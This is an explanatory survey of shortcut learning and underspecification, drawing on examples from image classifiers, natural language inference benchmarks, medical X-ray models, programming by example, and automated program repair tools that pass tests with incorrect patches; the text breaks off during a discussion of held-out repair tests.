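# Shortcut learning and underspecification in neural networks and program synthesis

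## What shortcuts and underspecification are

Shortcut learning occurs when a system learns a rule that works on the examples it was given and on similar ones, but fails in cases where the rule its designers wanted would still work. A training procedure is underspecified when it could return many different rules that perform equally well on its own checks. The two problems often occur together, because when several rules pass every check, the procedure may return one that its designers did not intend.

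Most of the research concerns neural networks, but the problem arises wherever a learner has only finite evidence. It is especially easy to see in program synthesis, the automatic search for a program that meets a specification. A spreadsheet user might show the software one example of how to transform a column of text. A vast number of programs reproduce that example, but the user wants only one particular behaviour.

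A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. To train one as a classifier, engineers collect inputs labeled with the right answers (the training data) and choose a loss, a number measuring how far the network's outputs are from those answers. They then run gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights slightly to lower the loss. This procedure doesn't specify which property of the input should determine the answer, so relying on any property that predicts the answer, called a cue, can lower the loss.

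### Stars, moons and four sets of rules

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always in the top right or bottom left corner, and the moons in the top left or bottom right. The network easily classified new pictures with the same layout. When the researchers broke the link between object and position, its accuracy fell to random guessing because it had learned the objects' positions instead of their shapes.

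New pictures with the old layout form an i.i.d. (independent and identically distributed) test, which uses held-out data from the same distribution as the training data. Engineers usually create one by shuffling all their data and setting part of it aside. The pictures with the new layout form an out-of-distribution (o.o.d.) test, whose data differ systematically from the training data.

The i.i.d. test missed the problem because its pictures come from the same distribution as the training pictures. Let P be that distribution and f a rule that assigns a label to each picture. The test estimates the probability that f(x) ≠ y when a picture x and its true label y are drawn from P. To score well, f needs to be approximately right only on the region of inputs that holds most of P's probability. A star in the top left corner has probability zero under P, so calling it a moon doesn't increase f's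 error under P.

Geirhos and colleagues arrange decision rules in four nested sets:

all rules ⊇ rules that fit the training data ⊇ rules that also pass the i.i.d. test ⊇ the intended solution

The widest set includes useless rules, such as answering "star" whenever the image contains a white pixel (moons contain white pixels too). Some rules fit the training data only by memorising it. A table that stores every training picture with its label, and guesses on anything else, makes no errors in training but does no better than chance on new pictures in the i.i.d. test. This is overfitting. At least three rules work on both the training data and the i.i.d. test: classifying by shape, by the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller), or by location. Only the shape rule keeps working when the objects change place and size. Shape is also what people normally have in mind when they sort such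 pictures, so the shape rule is the intended solution and the other two are shortcuts.

An o.o.d. test exposes a shortcut only if it changes the cue that the shortcut relies on. A model that counts pixels would fail a test that randomises the size of the objects, but a model that uses location would still pass if the stars and moons stayed in their usual corners. A good o.o.d. score is therefore evidence against particular shortcuts, but the model may still have others.

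A model that has learned a shortcut can still generalise, but in a direction nobody intended. The location rule generalises well to new pictures with objects in the familiar corners, whatever those objects are. Geirhos and colleagues describe image classifiers that extend their rule far beyond the training data and label an abstract pattern "guitar" with high confidence, though no person would take it for one.

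A shortcut appears only when the data allow it and the learner's inductive bias leads to it. Inductive bias is everything apart from the data that steers a learner towards one fitting solution rather than another. In a network this includes the architecture (how the units connect), the loss and the details of the optimiser. Geirhos and colleagues also include the training data, but keeping it separate makes it easier to say where a shortcut came from. The stars-and-moons network was fully connected, with a separate weight for every position in the image. A convolutional network applies the same filters everywhere, and Geirhos and colleagues note that this design would have prevented the location shortcut, even though the data would have been just as ambiguous.

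Stars occupied two opposite corners and moons the other two, so neither height nor left-right position predicts the answer alone, and the network had to combine them. A person would probably find shape easier, so we should be careful about saying that the network took the easiest rule.

Animals do something similar, which comparative psychologists call unintended cue learning. Geirhos and colleagues recount a secondhand anecdote about rats that appeared to navigate a maze by subtle differences in colour but were actually smelling the paint. It illustrates how a high test score can leave the ability behind it unknown.

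### Many good predictors, one arbitrary choice

Underspecification is a property of the procedure that produces rules, whereas a shortcut is one kind of rule. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2022) defines a pipeline as the full procedure for training and validating a predictor, and calls it underspecified when it can return many distinct predictors that do equally well on the test. Which predictor it returns may depend on the random numbers that set the initial weights, the order of the training examples, or even the hardware. *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning* (D'Amour and Heller, 2021) describes underspecification less formally, as a gap between the requirements that practitioners have in mind and those that the pipeline enforces.

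Statisticians already called part of this the Rashomon effect, the existence of many models that fit the same data equally well. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) traces the effect to Leo Breiman's 2001 work. D'Amour and colleagues add that engineers treat these models as interchangeable because their test scores match, and then deploy one in settings where the models behave differently.

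The 2020 preprint of their paper illustrates the idea with a simple epidemic model whose algebra can be done by hand. In the standard version, infected people pass on the disease at a rate β and remain infectious for D days on average. While nearly everyone is still susceptible, the number of infected people grows roughly as e^((β − 1/D)t). Early case counts therefore determine the difference β − 1/D but provide almost no other information about the two parameters.

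For example, β = 0.2 with D = 10 and β = 0.35 with D = 4 both give a growth rate of 0.1 a day, and so the same early curve. But each early case infects R = βD other people, which is 2 for the first pair and 1.4 for the second. If almost nobody is immune at the start, the largest share of the population infected at any one time is 1 − (1 + ln R)/R, or about 15% for the first pair and under 5% for the second. That difference would matter a great deal to a hospital planner, but the early data cannot determine which pair the fitting routine returns, and the routine's starting point may.

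D'Amour and colleagues looked for the same thing in practice by training models repeatedly with different random seeds and comparing them on stress tests, evaluations that each probe one required behaviour the i.i.d. test does not check. If the runs differ on a stress test while their i.i.d. scores agree, the pipeline does not determine the tested behaviour. *Certifying Interventional Agreement* formally defines the minimal stress test needed to decide between two candidates.

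Agreement between runs is weaker evidence about underspecification than disagreement is. If the inductive bias of a fully connected network always favours location over shape, a hundred runs on stars and moons will all produce location rules. On a strict reading of the definition, this pipeline is not underspecified, because it returns only one kind of predictor. It still seems more useful to call it underspecified, because a shape rule would also have passed its checks, and a small change to the architecture might produce one.

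### When the shortcut really does score better

The rival rules discussed so far score equally well on the i.i.d. test, but sometimes the shortcut scores higher. D'Amour and colleagues distinguish this case from underspecification and describe it as a structural problem, a mismatch or conflict between the training setting and the setting of use.

Their preprint discusses surgical markings in photographs of skin lesions. Doctors tend to mark lesions that already worry them, so ink on the skin can predict cancer. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that the best classifier using only the lesion's appearance reaches 90% accuracy, and that adding the ink raises this to 95%. A pipeline that selects for i.i.d. accuracy will then produce models that use the ink whatever the random seed, and more data of the same kind will only make this more reliable. The training objective rewards using the ink,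 but the model will do badly in a clinic where lesions have not yet been marked.

The difference matters most when someone tries to fix the problem. When the rules tie on i.i.d. accuracy, a designer can add a requirement ("ignore location") without lowering it, since some rule that meets the requirement already scores as well as any other. Under structural conflict, the intended solution has a lower i.i.d. score, so choosing it means accepting a worse result on the standard benchmark.

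The strength of the correlation between the shortcut cue and the label does not by itself determine whether the cues tie or conflict. Researchers often call a misleading association like this a spurious correlation, and *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) criticises the most formal earlier definition of the term for leaving out correlations of exactly one. The stars and moons example has such a correlation, because location always predicts the label in training. Shape, the core cue (the one that belongs to the intended solution), always predicts it too, so the two cues tie. If the shapes had been blurred enough to cause occasional mistakes, the same perfect location cue would have produced a conflict. When the correlation is perfect, the training data also contain no exceptions, such as a star in a moon's corner, that might reveal the shortcut or teach the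 network to drop it.

### Programs from examples

Program synthesis has the same ambiguity, but it is easier to inspect because the candidate programs are text. *Program Synthesis* (Gulwani, Polozov and Singh, 2017) characterises a synthesiser by how users express their intent, the space of programs it searches, and the search technique it uses.

A specification expresses the user's intent. It can be a logical formula that relates inputs to outputs, which is precise but often about as hard to write as the program itself. It can also be a step-by-step trace, a description in ordinary language, or a few input-output pairs. Synthesis from such pairs is called programming by example. Its best-known product is Flash Fill, a Microsoft Excel feature that completes a column after the user fills in a cell or two.

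The space of programs is normally defined by a small language made for the task, with a grammar that specifies how its pieces can combine. The simplest search technique is enumeration, which generates programs in some order, often shortest first, runs each on the examples, and keeps those that reproduce the outputs. Other techniques work backwards from the desired output or use a constraint solver.

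Let L be the language and (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ) the examples. The version space is the set of all programs p in L such that p(xᵢ) = yᵢ for every i. A further example can remove programs from the version space but never add any. The problem is that many programs remain. *Introduction to Program Synthesis* (Solar-Lezama, 2018) gives the specification factorial(6) = 720, which an enormous number of functions besides the factorial satisfy.

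Ellis and Gulwani (2017), in *Learning to Learn Programs from Examples*, use a more everyday case. A user wants the year from each entry in a column of untidy bibliographic entries and supplies one example, in which "Missing page numbers, 1993" should give "1993". Ellis and Gulwani name four readings of this request, which give the following results on the three rows of their table.

| Program | "Missing page numbers, 1993" | "64-67, 1995" | "1992 (1-27)" |
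|---|---|---|---|
| First number | 1993 | 64 | 1992 |
| Last number | 1993 | 1995 | 27 |
| First number after a comma | 1993 | 1995 | no output |
| The constant "1993" | 1993 | 1993 | 1993 |
| What the user wants | 1993 | 1995 | 1992 |

All four programs fit the example, but none is correct on every row. Adding a second example can still leave wrong programs that fit. If the user adds the third row, "first number" still fits but returns 64 for the second row. If the user adds the second row instead, "last number" and "first number after a comma" still fit, but both fail on the third. A program that looks for a year is correct on every row, but as Ellis and Gulwani point out, extracting the first number takes a shorter program. A synthesiser that always prefers the shorter of two fitting programs will therefore choose "first number" over the intended program when both fit.

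More examples would eventually identify the intended program, but users dislike giving them. According to Ellis and Gulwani, Microsoft refused to ship Flash Fill until it could learn common tasks from a single example. Researchers are therefore interested in ranking the candidate programs or asking the user a well-chosen question.

Ellis and Gulwani put the size of a version space on the order of 10^100 programs in real-world scenarios, while Gulwani and colleagues give a figure of up to 10^20 for data-cleaning tasks. These numbers depend heavily on the language, and they count program texts, not behaviours. For instance, there are five ways to bracket a sum of four terms, and all five compute the same thing. The number of different outputs a user might see is far smaller, but there is still more than one, which can cause problems.

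Synthesisers cannot store 10^100 programs one by one, so they use a compact representation, the version space algebra, that stores the alternatives for each part of a program separately. Gulwani and colleagues give a small example in which a program returns either one of two constants or a substring of the input, with two possible start positions and three possible end positions. Seven stored alternatives then represent 2 + 2 × 3 = 8 programs. Because the numbers of options for independent choices multiply together, a hundred such choices with ten options each would cover 10^100 programs while storing only a thousand options.

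The choice of language is a strong inductive bias. Solar-Lezama defines a small language for manipulating lists and gives one example, in which the list 1 to 8 becomes the list 8 to 1. Infinitely many programs in a general-purpose language would match this example, but the shortest match in the small language is the correct program for reversing a list. The language's designer has made certain unwanted rules awkward or impossible to express, roughly as the designer of a convolutional network does for stars and moons.

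### How far the two settings match

| Role | Neural network | Program synthesis |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate solution | A setting of the weights | The text of a program |
| Space of candidates | Architecture | Language or grammar |
| Evidence about the task | Labelled training data | Examples, tests or a formula |
| Measure of fit | Training loss | Tests passed |
| Search | Gradient descent | Enumeration, deduction, constraint solving |
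| Preference among fitting candidates | Architecture, loss, optimiser | Search order, ranking function |
| Candidates left over | Predictors with near-equal test scores | Version space |

Solar-Lezama says machine learning can be seen as a special case of program synthesis, with data as the specification. On this account, the main difference is that machine learning works with a few tightly restricted families of functions, while synthesis aims at general ones, including programs with loops and recursion. *Deep learning as program synthesis* (Zach Furman, 2026) hypothesizes that deep learning succeeds because it searches for simple algorithms built from reusable parts. Furman grants that gradient descent on continuous weights looks nothing like enumeration of discrete programs. Another difference is that a program's parts, such as functions and variables, are visible, while researchers must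 first argue about what should count as a part of a network.

The rows on search and on candidates are therefore fairly loose analogies. The mismatch in the last row causes more confusion in practice. A network's rule is normally called a shortcut only after the network has passed an i.i.d. test on hundreds or thousands of held-out cases. A version space contains every program that fits the given examples, whether or not it would pass such a test. In the scheme of Geirhos and colleagues, it corresponds to the set of rules that fit the training data, not the smaller set that also passes the i.i.d. test.

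This explains a difference in how researchers use the word "overfitting". Machine-learning researchers usually reserve it for rules that fail on new data of the same kind. Gulwani and colleagues use it more broadly, to include programs that fit the examples but miss what the user intended. They say that most programs consistent with a single example, such as turning "John Smith" into "Smith, J.", overfit it. In this sense, the constant "1993" and the program "last number" are both overfitted. The constant has memorised one answer and will fail on nearly every other row, while "last number" would pass an i.i.d. test on a long list in which almost every entry ends with its year, so only "last number" is a shortcut in the terms used for networks.

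Neural networks and program synthesis also differ in how they handle noise. Data for neural networks usually contain errors and irreducible uncertainty, which is how a shortcut can be more accurate than the intended solution. Synthesis has traditionally required a program to match every example exactly. If every example is correct and the language can express the intended program, that program fits perfectly, so structural conflict in the strict sense cannot arise. A wrong program can at best fit equally well and be chosen on some other ground, such as length. Solar-Lezama notes that this difference is shrinking as synthesis researchers take more interest in noisy examples.

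In both settings, "intended" refers to a person's purpose, which the data and the code do not determine. Geirhos and colleagues say that the intended solution depends on the observer, and that the aim is not always to match human judgement, since a medical system might be meant to improve on it. Gulwani and colleagues observe that users often do not know the full scope of what they want until they start working with a programmer or a synthesiser. In Solar-Lezama's list example, turning 1 to 8 into 8 to 1 could mean "reverse the list" or "sort it in descending order", and the small language can express both. For a user who wants the largest number first, the short reversal program is a shortcut that will fail on unsorted lists.

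## Shortcuts found by auditing trained classifiers

The stars-and-moons data contained a shortcut by design. In an audit, researchers take a dataset or model made for ordinary use and try to work out which cue produces the answers. They usually remove a cue, or make it conflict with the intended one, and measure how the model's accuracy changes.

### Answering from half the question

In natural language inference, a system reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the hypothesis follows from the premise (entailment), contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). Two large datasets for this task, SNLI and MultiNLI, came from crowd workers who read a premise and wrote one hypothesis for each label.

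Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses without their premises. The label describes how the two sentences relate, so this classifier should do little better than always choosing the most common label, which is right about 35% of the time. It scored 67.0% on SNLI, and 53.9% and 52.3% on MultiNLI's two test sets.

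The workers' habits explain much of this. They often wrote contradictions by negating something, so "nobody" and "no" predict that label. They wrote neutral hypotheses by adding a reason or purpose, which also made those hypotheses longer. They wrote entailments by replacing a specific word with a general one, such as "dog" with "animal". SNLI's instructions gave "There are animals outdoors" as an example, which probably encouraged this habit.

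A test like this, called a partial-input baseline, shows that the data contain a cue, but a model that sees both sentences might still ignore it. Gururangan and colleagues divided the test examples into easy ones, which the hypothesis-only classifier got right, and hard ones, which it got wrong. The best of three full systems scored 93.4% on SNLI's easy examples and 72.7% on the hard ones. They concluded that such systems rely heavily on the workers' habits. The gap supports their conclusion, although easy examples may also be easy for other reasons. But a system that used only the hypothesis-only classifier's cues would have scored close to zero on the hard examples, so the best system must also have used the premise.

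*Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that hypothesis-only classifiers do well on datasets written by large language models (LLMs), as they do on those written by crowd workers. Classifiers trained on one LLM's sentences did much better on other LLMs' sentences than on SNLI, which suggests that different LLMs leave similar cues in their text.

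Auditors can run the same test on vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, by removing the picture. The results vary widely between sets of questions. In *SurgCheck* (2026), a model fine-tuned on questions about surgical images scored 79.4% on identifying the action taking place, and still scored 72.6% without the image. Its scores on questions about spatial relations did depend on the image. In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026), which uses a benchmark with carefully controlled phrasing, open models scored 40–69% on the basic questions with the image but only 5–9% without it. In *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026), removing the images barely changed scores on three tasks but lowered others by up to 60 points. One model, Gemma4-31B, scored 100% without images on a five-option question about volume, where the answer options had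 a fixed layout.

We learn less from removing only part of the picture. *Seeing without Looking* (2026) reports that two models lost only about 3% on POPE, a benchmark of questions about whether an object is present, after researchers discarded a random 75% of the image tokens (the pieces a model divides a picture into). The paper puts this result under the heading "Vision is not Needed". However, the remaining quarter came from all over the picture and may well be enough to recognize an object.

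A model can also answer without the evidence by using knowledge from its training. In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) removed the evidence passages from 1,519 yes/no biomedical questions. The models kept 64–89% of their above-chance performance, although a classifier trained on the questions alone did no better than always giving the most common answer. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis think biomedical knowledge is the most likely explanation.

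### HANS and the word-overlap rules

Instead of hiding part of the input, an auditor can write examples on which a suspected shortcut gives the wrong answer. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, did this for three rules that a system might learn from MultiNLI. Each rule answers "entailment" under a different condition:

- **Lexical overlap:** every word of the hypothesis appears in the premise. The rule fails on "The doctor was paid by the actor", which does not entail "The doctor paid the actor".
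- **Subsequence:** the hypothesis is an unbroken stretch of the premise. The rule fails on "The doctor near the actor danced", which does not entail "The actor danced".
- **Constituent:** the hypothesis is a complete grammatical unit of the premise. The rule fails on "If the artist slept, the actor ran", which does not entail "The artist slept".

McCoy and colleagues' test set, HANS, has 30,000 sentence pairs generated from templates, and each rule gives the right answer on half of the pairs that test it. They chose nouns and verbs that made every sentence plausible, so that a model could not reject a hypothesis for being absurd. When a pair depended on a verb's grammar, they used only verbs that appeared at least 50 times in MultiNLI in the relevant constructions.

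BERT, then a leading language model, scored 84% on MultiNLI after training on it. It scored at least 95% on the HANS pairs where the rules give the right answer. On the pairs where the rules give the wrong answer, it scored 16%, 4% and 16% for the three rules, well below the 50% expected from guessing. Crowd workers also found HANS hard, averaging 76%, but they did about equally well on both kinds of pair, so the difficulty of the sentences cannot explain BERT's uneven errors.

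McCoy and colleagues then added 30,000 HANS-like examples to the training data, about 8% of MultiNLI's size, and BERT's score rose to 100% on every part of HANS. The architecture could evidently represent the right distinctions. But when they withheld some sentence types from the added data, the results on those types were mixed, and BERT still scored 0% on one kind of passive sentence. Model design also mattered, since a model that used grammatical parse trees made fewer of these errors than two others trained on the same data.

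Repeating the original training procedure still produces the failure. *UNMASK* (2026), a study of methods for finding and removing shortcuts in text classifiers, includes an ordinarily trained BERT. The BERT results are averages over three runs that differed widely on lexical overlap. In LLMs the failure has shrunk, but unevenly. *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) tested several LLMs on HANS pairs without worked examples. The table gives accuracy on the pairs where each rule fails.

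| Model | Lexical overlap | Subsequence | Constituent |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT (McCoy and colleagues) | 16% | 4% | 16% |
| BERT (*UNMASK*) | 9.5% | 1.4% | 5.3% |
| LLaMA2-Chat-13B (Yuan and colleagues) | 42.2% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo (Yuan and colleagues) | 83.8% | 58.3% | 40.2% |
| GPT-4 (Yuan and colleagues) | 100% | 73.5% | 80.0% |

Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step raised its constituent score to 94% but lowered its subsequence score to 61.3%. Worked examples also had mixed effects. With three examples in the prompt, GPT-3.5-Turbo's lexical overlap score fell from 83.8% to 38.7%. *Lost in Inference* (Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues, 2024) found that examples greatly helped the Llama 3.1 and Mistral models on most inference benchmarks, and that larger models did better. The choice of examples may explain some of the difference. Yuan and colleagues took theirs from MultiNLI, where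 the overlap rules nearly always work, while Madaan and colleagues seem to have used each benchmark's own data.

Yuan and colleagues also tested the negation cue by adding an irrelevant true statement, such as "and green is not red", to each hypothesis. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 85.6% to 54.3%. Some of this drop seems to come from the strange padding itself rather than the word "not", because accuracy also fell to 67.4% when they inserted phrases such as "and red is red" five times.

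### Do current language models still use these cues?

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis returned to MultiNLI in November 2026 with eight LLMs. They deleted every noun from the sentences and measured how much of each model's advantage over guessing survived:

R = 100 × (score without nouns − chance) / (normal score − chance)

Qwen3.8-27B, for instance, scored 88.9% on the intact sentences and had an R of 63, which with three labels means about 68% accuracy on sentences with no nouns. Across the seven LLMs that answered without reasoning first, R was 36–70 on MultiNLI but only 14–29 on ANLI, a benchmark for which people were asked to write hypotheses that fooled strong models. Grok 4.7, the one model that reasoned first, had similar values on both (43 and 38), though it was tested on only 400 items from each.

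The models might have memorised MultiNLI, which is old and widely copied. To rule this out, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis had two other LLMs write new hypotheses for sentences added to Wikipedia since September 2026. Some hypotheses followed MultiNLI's style, and others avoided its best-known cues. Without nouns, all eight models retained more on the MultiNLI-style items (50–75) than on the cue-free ones (37–57). When the researchers kept only nouns and verbs, which removes words such as "not" and "never", the order reversed in all seven models they tested. This is good evidence that the models can use the old cues on sentences they have never seen. However, the two styles had only 316 items in total, and only one person checked most of them.

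A model given only half the words has to guess from what is left, as a person would, so this experiment doesn't show that the cues decide its answers on intact sentences. The same models scored 93–98% on intact items without the cues, so they no longer need the shortcut to answer correctly.

Models may now rely on other cues. *Metaphor and Large Language Models* (2025) reports that LLMs do better on inferences about metaphors when the two sentences are shorter and share more words, though this is only a correlation. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) tested a less obvious cue, the pattern of parts of speech in a sentence. A trained model still answered "France" when given "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", a meaningless string with the same pattern as "Where is Paris located?"

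Shaib and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo-2 models on synthetic facts in which each subject area had its own sentence pattern. The largest model completed 94% of facts correctly in the usual pattern, but only 40% when the same kind of fact appeared in another area's pattern. Replacing key words with their antonyms while keeping the usual pattern lowered accuracy only from 94% to 93%.

Shaib and colleagues have weaker evidence about models already in use. When judging the mood of tweets, with synonyms substituted into the prompts, GPT-4o scored 0.69 on familiar prompt templates and 0.36 on unfamiliar ones. Llama-4-Maverick scored 0.33 on both. But the researchers counted a template as familiar if the model had answered correctly with its original wording, and as unfamiliar if it had not. A model that fails on the original wording will probably fail again after a few synonyms are substituted, so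 this sorting creates part of the gap. They also note that they could not confirm what GPT-4o's training data contained, and that they tested no reasoning models.

### Texture against shape

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested four networks on images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. The networks had been trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. The researchers made the images with style transfer, which repaints one picture with the texture of another. They used only source pictures that all four networks already classified correctly, so that each network could recognise either the shape or the texture alone.

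Human observers, given neutral instructions to click on the object they saw, chose the shape in 95.9% of the answers that matched either cue. ResNet-50 did so in 22.1%, and the other three networks in 17.2% to 42.9%.

A further experiment showed how little classifying ImageNet pictures depends on shape. A network restricted to patches of 9 × 9 pixels had the correct label among its top five predictions for 70.0% of the pictures. Geirhos and colleagues then repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer helped identify the object. The patch network reached 10.0% on this version, even after training on it, while a full ResNet-50 trained on it reached 79.0%. This training also raised the ResNet-50's share of shape answers on the conflict images from 22% to 81% and made it more robust to almost every kind of image distortion, except blurring. But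 its top-prediction accuracy on ordinary ImageNet fell from 76.1% to 60.2%. Training on both sets and then fine-tuning on ordinary pictures eliminated this drop.

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues dispute this interpretation in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025). They argue that forcing a model to choose between two cues confounds the measurement, so they suppressed shape, texture and colour separately and measured how much performance fell each time. By this measure, convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape, and newer architectures and training methods substantially reduce that reliance. Medical imaging models rely more on colour, and remote-sensing models more on texture.

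The two results conflict less than their titles suggest. Geirhos and colleagues counted a picture of many bottles side by side as a "bottle texture", although each bottle has its own shape. They would therefore often have scored a network that looked for small local shapes as answering by texture. Both studies are compatible with networks that neglect an object's overall outline, which seems a safer description of the old shortcut.

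### X-rays that reveal the hospital

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. Pneumonia was present in about 34% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai and about 1% of those from the National Institutes of Health. Networks could identify which of these two an X-ray came from more than 99.9% of the time, so they could use the hospital as a cue for pneumonia.

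A model trained on both sources had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from those sources. (AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random patient with the disease above a random patient without it, so guessing gives 0.5.) At the third hospital system, Indiana University, its AUC was 0.815. Other differences between hospitals could have caused that drop, so Zech and colleagues resampled the training images to control how common pneumonia was at each source. When they made it ten times as common at one source as at the other, the model did better on new images from those two sources but not on images from Indiana. This is a real example of the structural conflict described earlier, in which using the shortcut improves the i.i.d. score.

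Shortcuts were even easier to learn in COVID-19 detection, because researchers in a hurry often took their positive and negative X-rays from different collections. *AI for Radiographic COVID-19 Detection Selects Shortcuts over Signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2021) found that models trained on such data relied on features like the printed letters that mark a patient's left or right side, and that their accuracy fell at new hospitals.

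A drop in performance is not enough to show that a classifier learned a shortcut. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, found that a COVID-19 model's AUC fell from 0.76 to 0.67 on a second set of patients from the same institution. The second set extended almost a year further into the pandemic, so the patients or the disease may have changed.

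More recent work examines medical foundation models, which are large networks that other developers adapt to many tasks. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) tests ten that process images of tissue. Laboratories stain tissue differently, and the models' internal representations predicted the medical centre more accurately than the tissue source or the type of cancer. The review *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) points out that predicting the centre from a representation does not prove that the model relies on it. The 2025 study also found stronger evidence of reliance, because mistakes about the type of cancer traced back to images of other types from the same centre. *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) makes a cleaner comparison by using benchmarks that match the biological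 class across centres.

*RoentMod* (2025) describes a generative model that edits chest X-rays, so a researcher can add one disease and see whether a classifier's predictions for other diseases change. These predictions changed both in a foundation model and in conventional models trained to detect several diseases at once. The models had apparently learned that people with one disease are more likely to have others. Adding edited images to the training data removed the shortcut, at least in tests that used the same editing tool.

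### When is a predictive cue a mistake?

One can argue with some justification that using these cues is not a mistake, since they help predict the answer. Among the MultiNLI training examples that McCoy and colleagues counted as relevant to the lexical overlap rule, 2,158 support it and 261 contradict it, so the rule is right for 89% of them. Gururangan and colleagues make a related point, that the workers' habits skew the mix of examples without making any single example incorrect.

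Whether relying on the cue is a mistake depends on where people will use the model. *The Clever Hans Mirage*, a survey by Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026), explains that researchers call such cues spurious because their link to the label tends to change when the data change. For example, the hospital cue helps rank a mixed set of X-rays from Mount Sinai and the National Institutes of Health, but a doctor at either one sees only that hospital's patients, for whom the cue is always the same. The AUC of 0.931 therefore partly measures the model's ability to tell the two hospitals apart, which doesn't help doctors at either one.

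The cue in *RoentMod* is harder to judge, because a patient with one lung disease may be more likely to have another. A system that sorts patients by urgency could reasonably use that information, but it would mislead a radiologist who wants to know whether a particular disease is visible. The 2026 review raises the same problem for the hospital, which may be associated with the severity of disease as well as with the scanner. Forcing a model to ignore the hospital can remove a shortcut, a legitimate signal, or both.

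### Cues that nobody tested

Researchers tend to audit datasets they already suspect, so we cannot estimate from the published cases what share of classifiers use shortcuts. An average would probably mean little anyway, because results for vision-language models vary widely.

As with any out-of-distribution test, a good result rules out only the cues that the auditor thought to change. Removing a known cue can also create a new one. Gururangan and colleagues note that deleting every contradiction example containing "no" makes the word a sign of the other two labels.

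Some recent methods automate part of the search. *Auditing Tool Traces in Agentic LLMs* (2026) studies LLMs that consult several software tools before choosing a label. The auditor trains a simple word-based classifier on each tool's output separately, because a cue confined to one tool can get lost in the combined text. If a classifier finds a predictive pattern, the auditor deletes that class of text and runs the unchanged LLM again. As a control, the auditor also tries deleting some other recurring class of text. If performance drops a lot after the first deletion but changes little after the control, that is evidence that the LLM was using the cue. Nobody has to guess the cue in advance, but the method can find only patterns that a simple word-based classifier can learn.

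## Programs that pass their tests and are still wrong

Programmers check code by running tests, which compare the program's output on chosen inputs with the right answers. Researchers call a patch (a change to existing code) plausible if it passes every available test, and correct only if it also does what the developers want on other inputs. Even thousands of tests cover only a tiny fraction of a program's possible inputs. Tools that repair or write code can therefore produce plausible patches that are wrong, much as a classifier can pass an i.i.d. test by using a shortcut.

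### Repair by trial and error

Many automated repair tools use a procedure called generate-and-validate. Such a tool starts with a faulty program and a set of tests, at least one of which fails. It records which statements run during each test, and treats those that run mostly in failing tests as the likely location of the fault. It then edits those statements in many ways, runs the tests on each edited program, and keeps a patch that passes them all.

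GenProg, one of the best-known of these tools, deletes code or copies code from elsewhere in the same program. Its designers assumed that a programmer who made a mistake in one place probably wrote similar code correctly somewhere else. GenProg scores each candidate by the tests it passes, then recombines and alters the better ones. RSRepair tries random edits instead, and AE searches without randomness.

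Published results credited GenProg with fixing 55 of 105 bugs in large, real programs. In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) rechecked the patches from all three tools. For about half of the bugs or more, no patch they checked gave the right outputs even on the tests it had supposedly passed. Some of the test scripts checked only whether the program had finished without reporting an error, not what it printed.

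Most of the patches that did pass were also wrong. Of GenProg's 110 plausible patches, 104 were equivalent to deleting functionality, for example by removing a block of code or returning from a function early. Removing a faulty feature can be enough to pass tests that barely exercise it. Some of these patches deleted important safety checks and introduced security holes.

Qi and colleagues then built Kali, a tool that can only remove functionality. It deletes a line or block, forces a condition to always be true or false, or inserts an early return. The table gives the number of bugs in each category.

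| | GenProg | RSRepair | AE | Kali |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originally reported as fixed | 55 of 105 | 24 of 24 | 54 of 105 | – |
| At least one plausible patch | 18 | 10 | 27 | 27 |
| At least one correct patch | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |

Kali serves as a baseline, like the hypothesis-only classifiers described earlier. Nobody would expect a tool that only deletes code to be good at fixing bugs, so when it matches more elaborate tools, their scores are poor evidence that they can fix bugs. Qi and colleagues don't recommend Kali for producing repairs, but they say its deletions often show a developer where the fault is.

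Qi and colleagues corrected the scripts, added tests that exposed each wrong patch, and ran GenProg again on those bugs, but it found no patches. One likely reason is that its edits could rarely produce a correct patch. Another is that most of the bugs had only one failing test, so a candidate's score hardly changed until it passed every test, and GenProg had almost nothing to guide its search.

### One set of tests to repair, another to grade

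Qi and colleagues had to judge each patch individually. In *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, Smith, Barr and colleagues (2015) instead used held-out tests, as in machine learning. They collected 998 faulty versions of six small C programs that students had written for an introductory course. Each program had two independent sets of tests. The instructor wrote one from the assignment's requirements, and the researchers generated the other, mostly automatically, to cover every branch of a correct solution.

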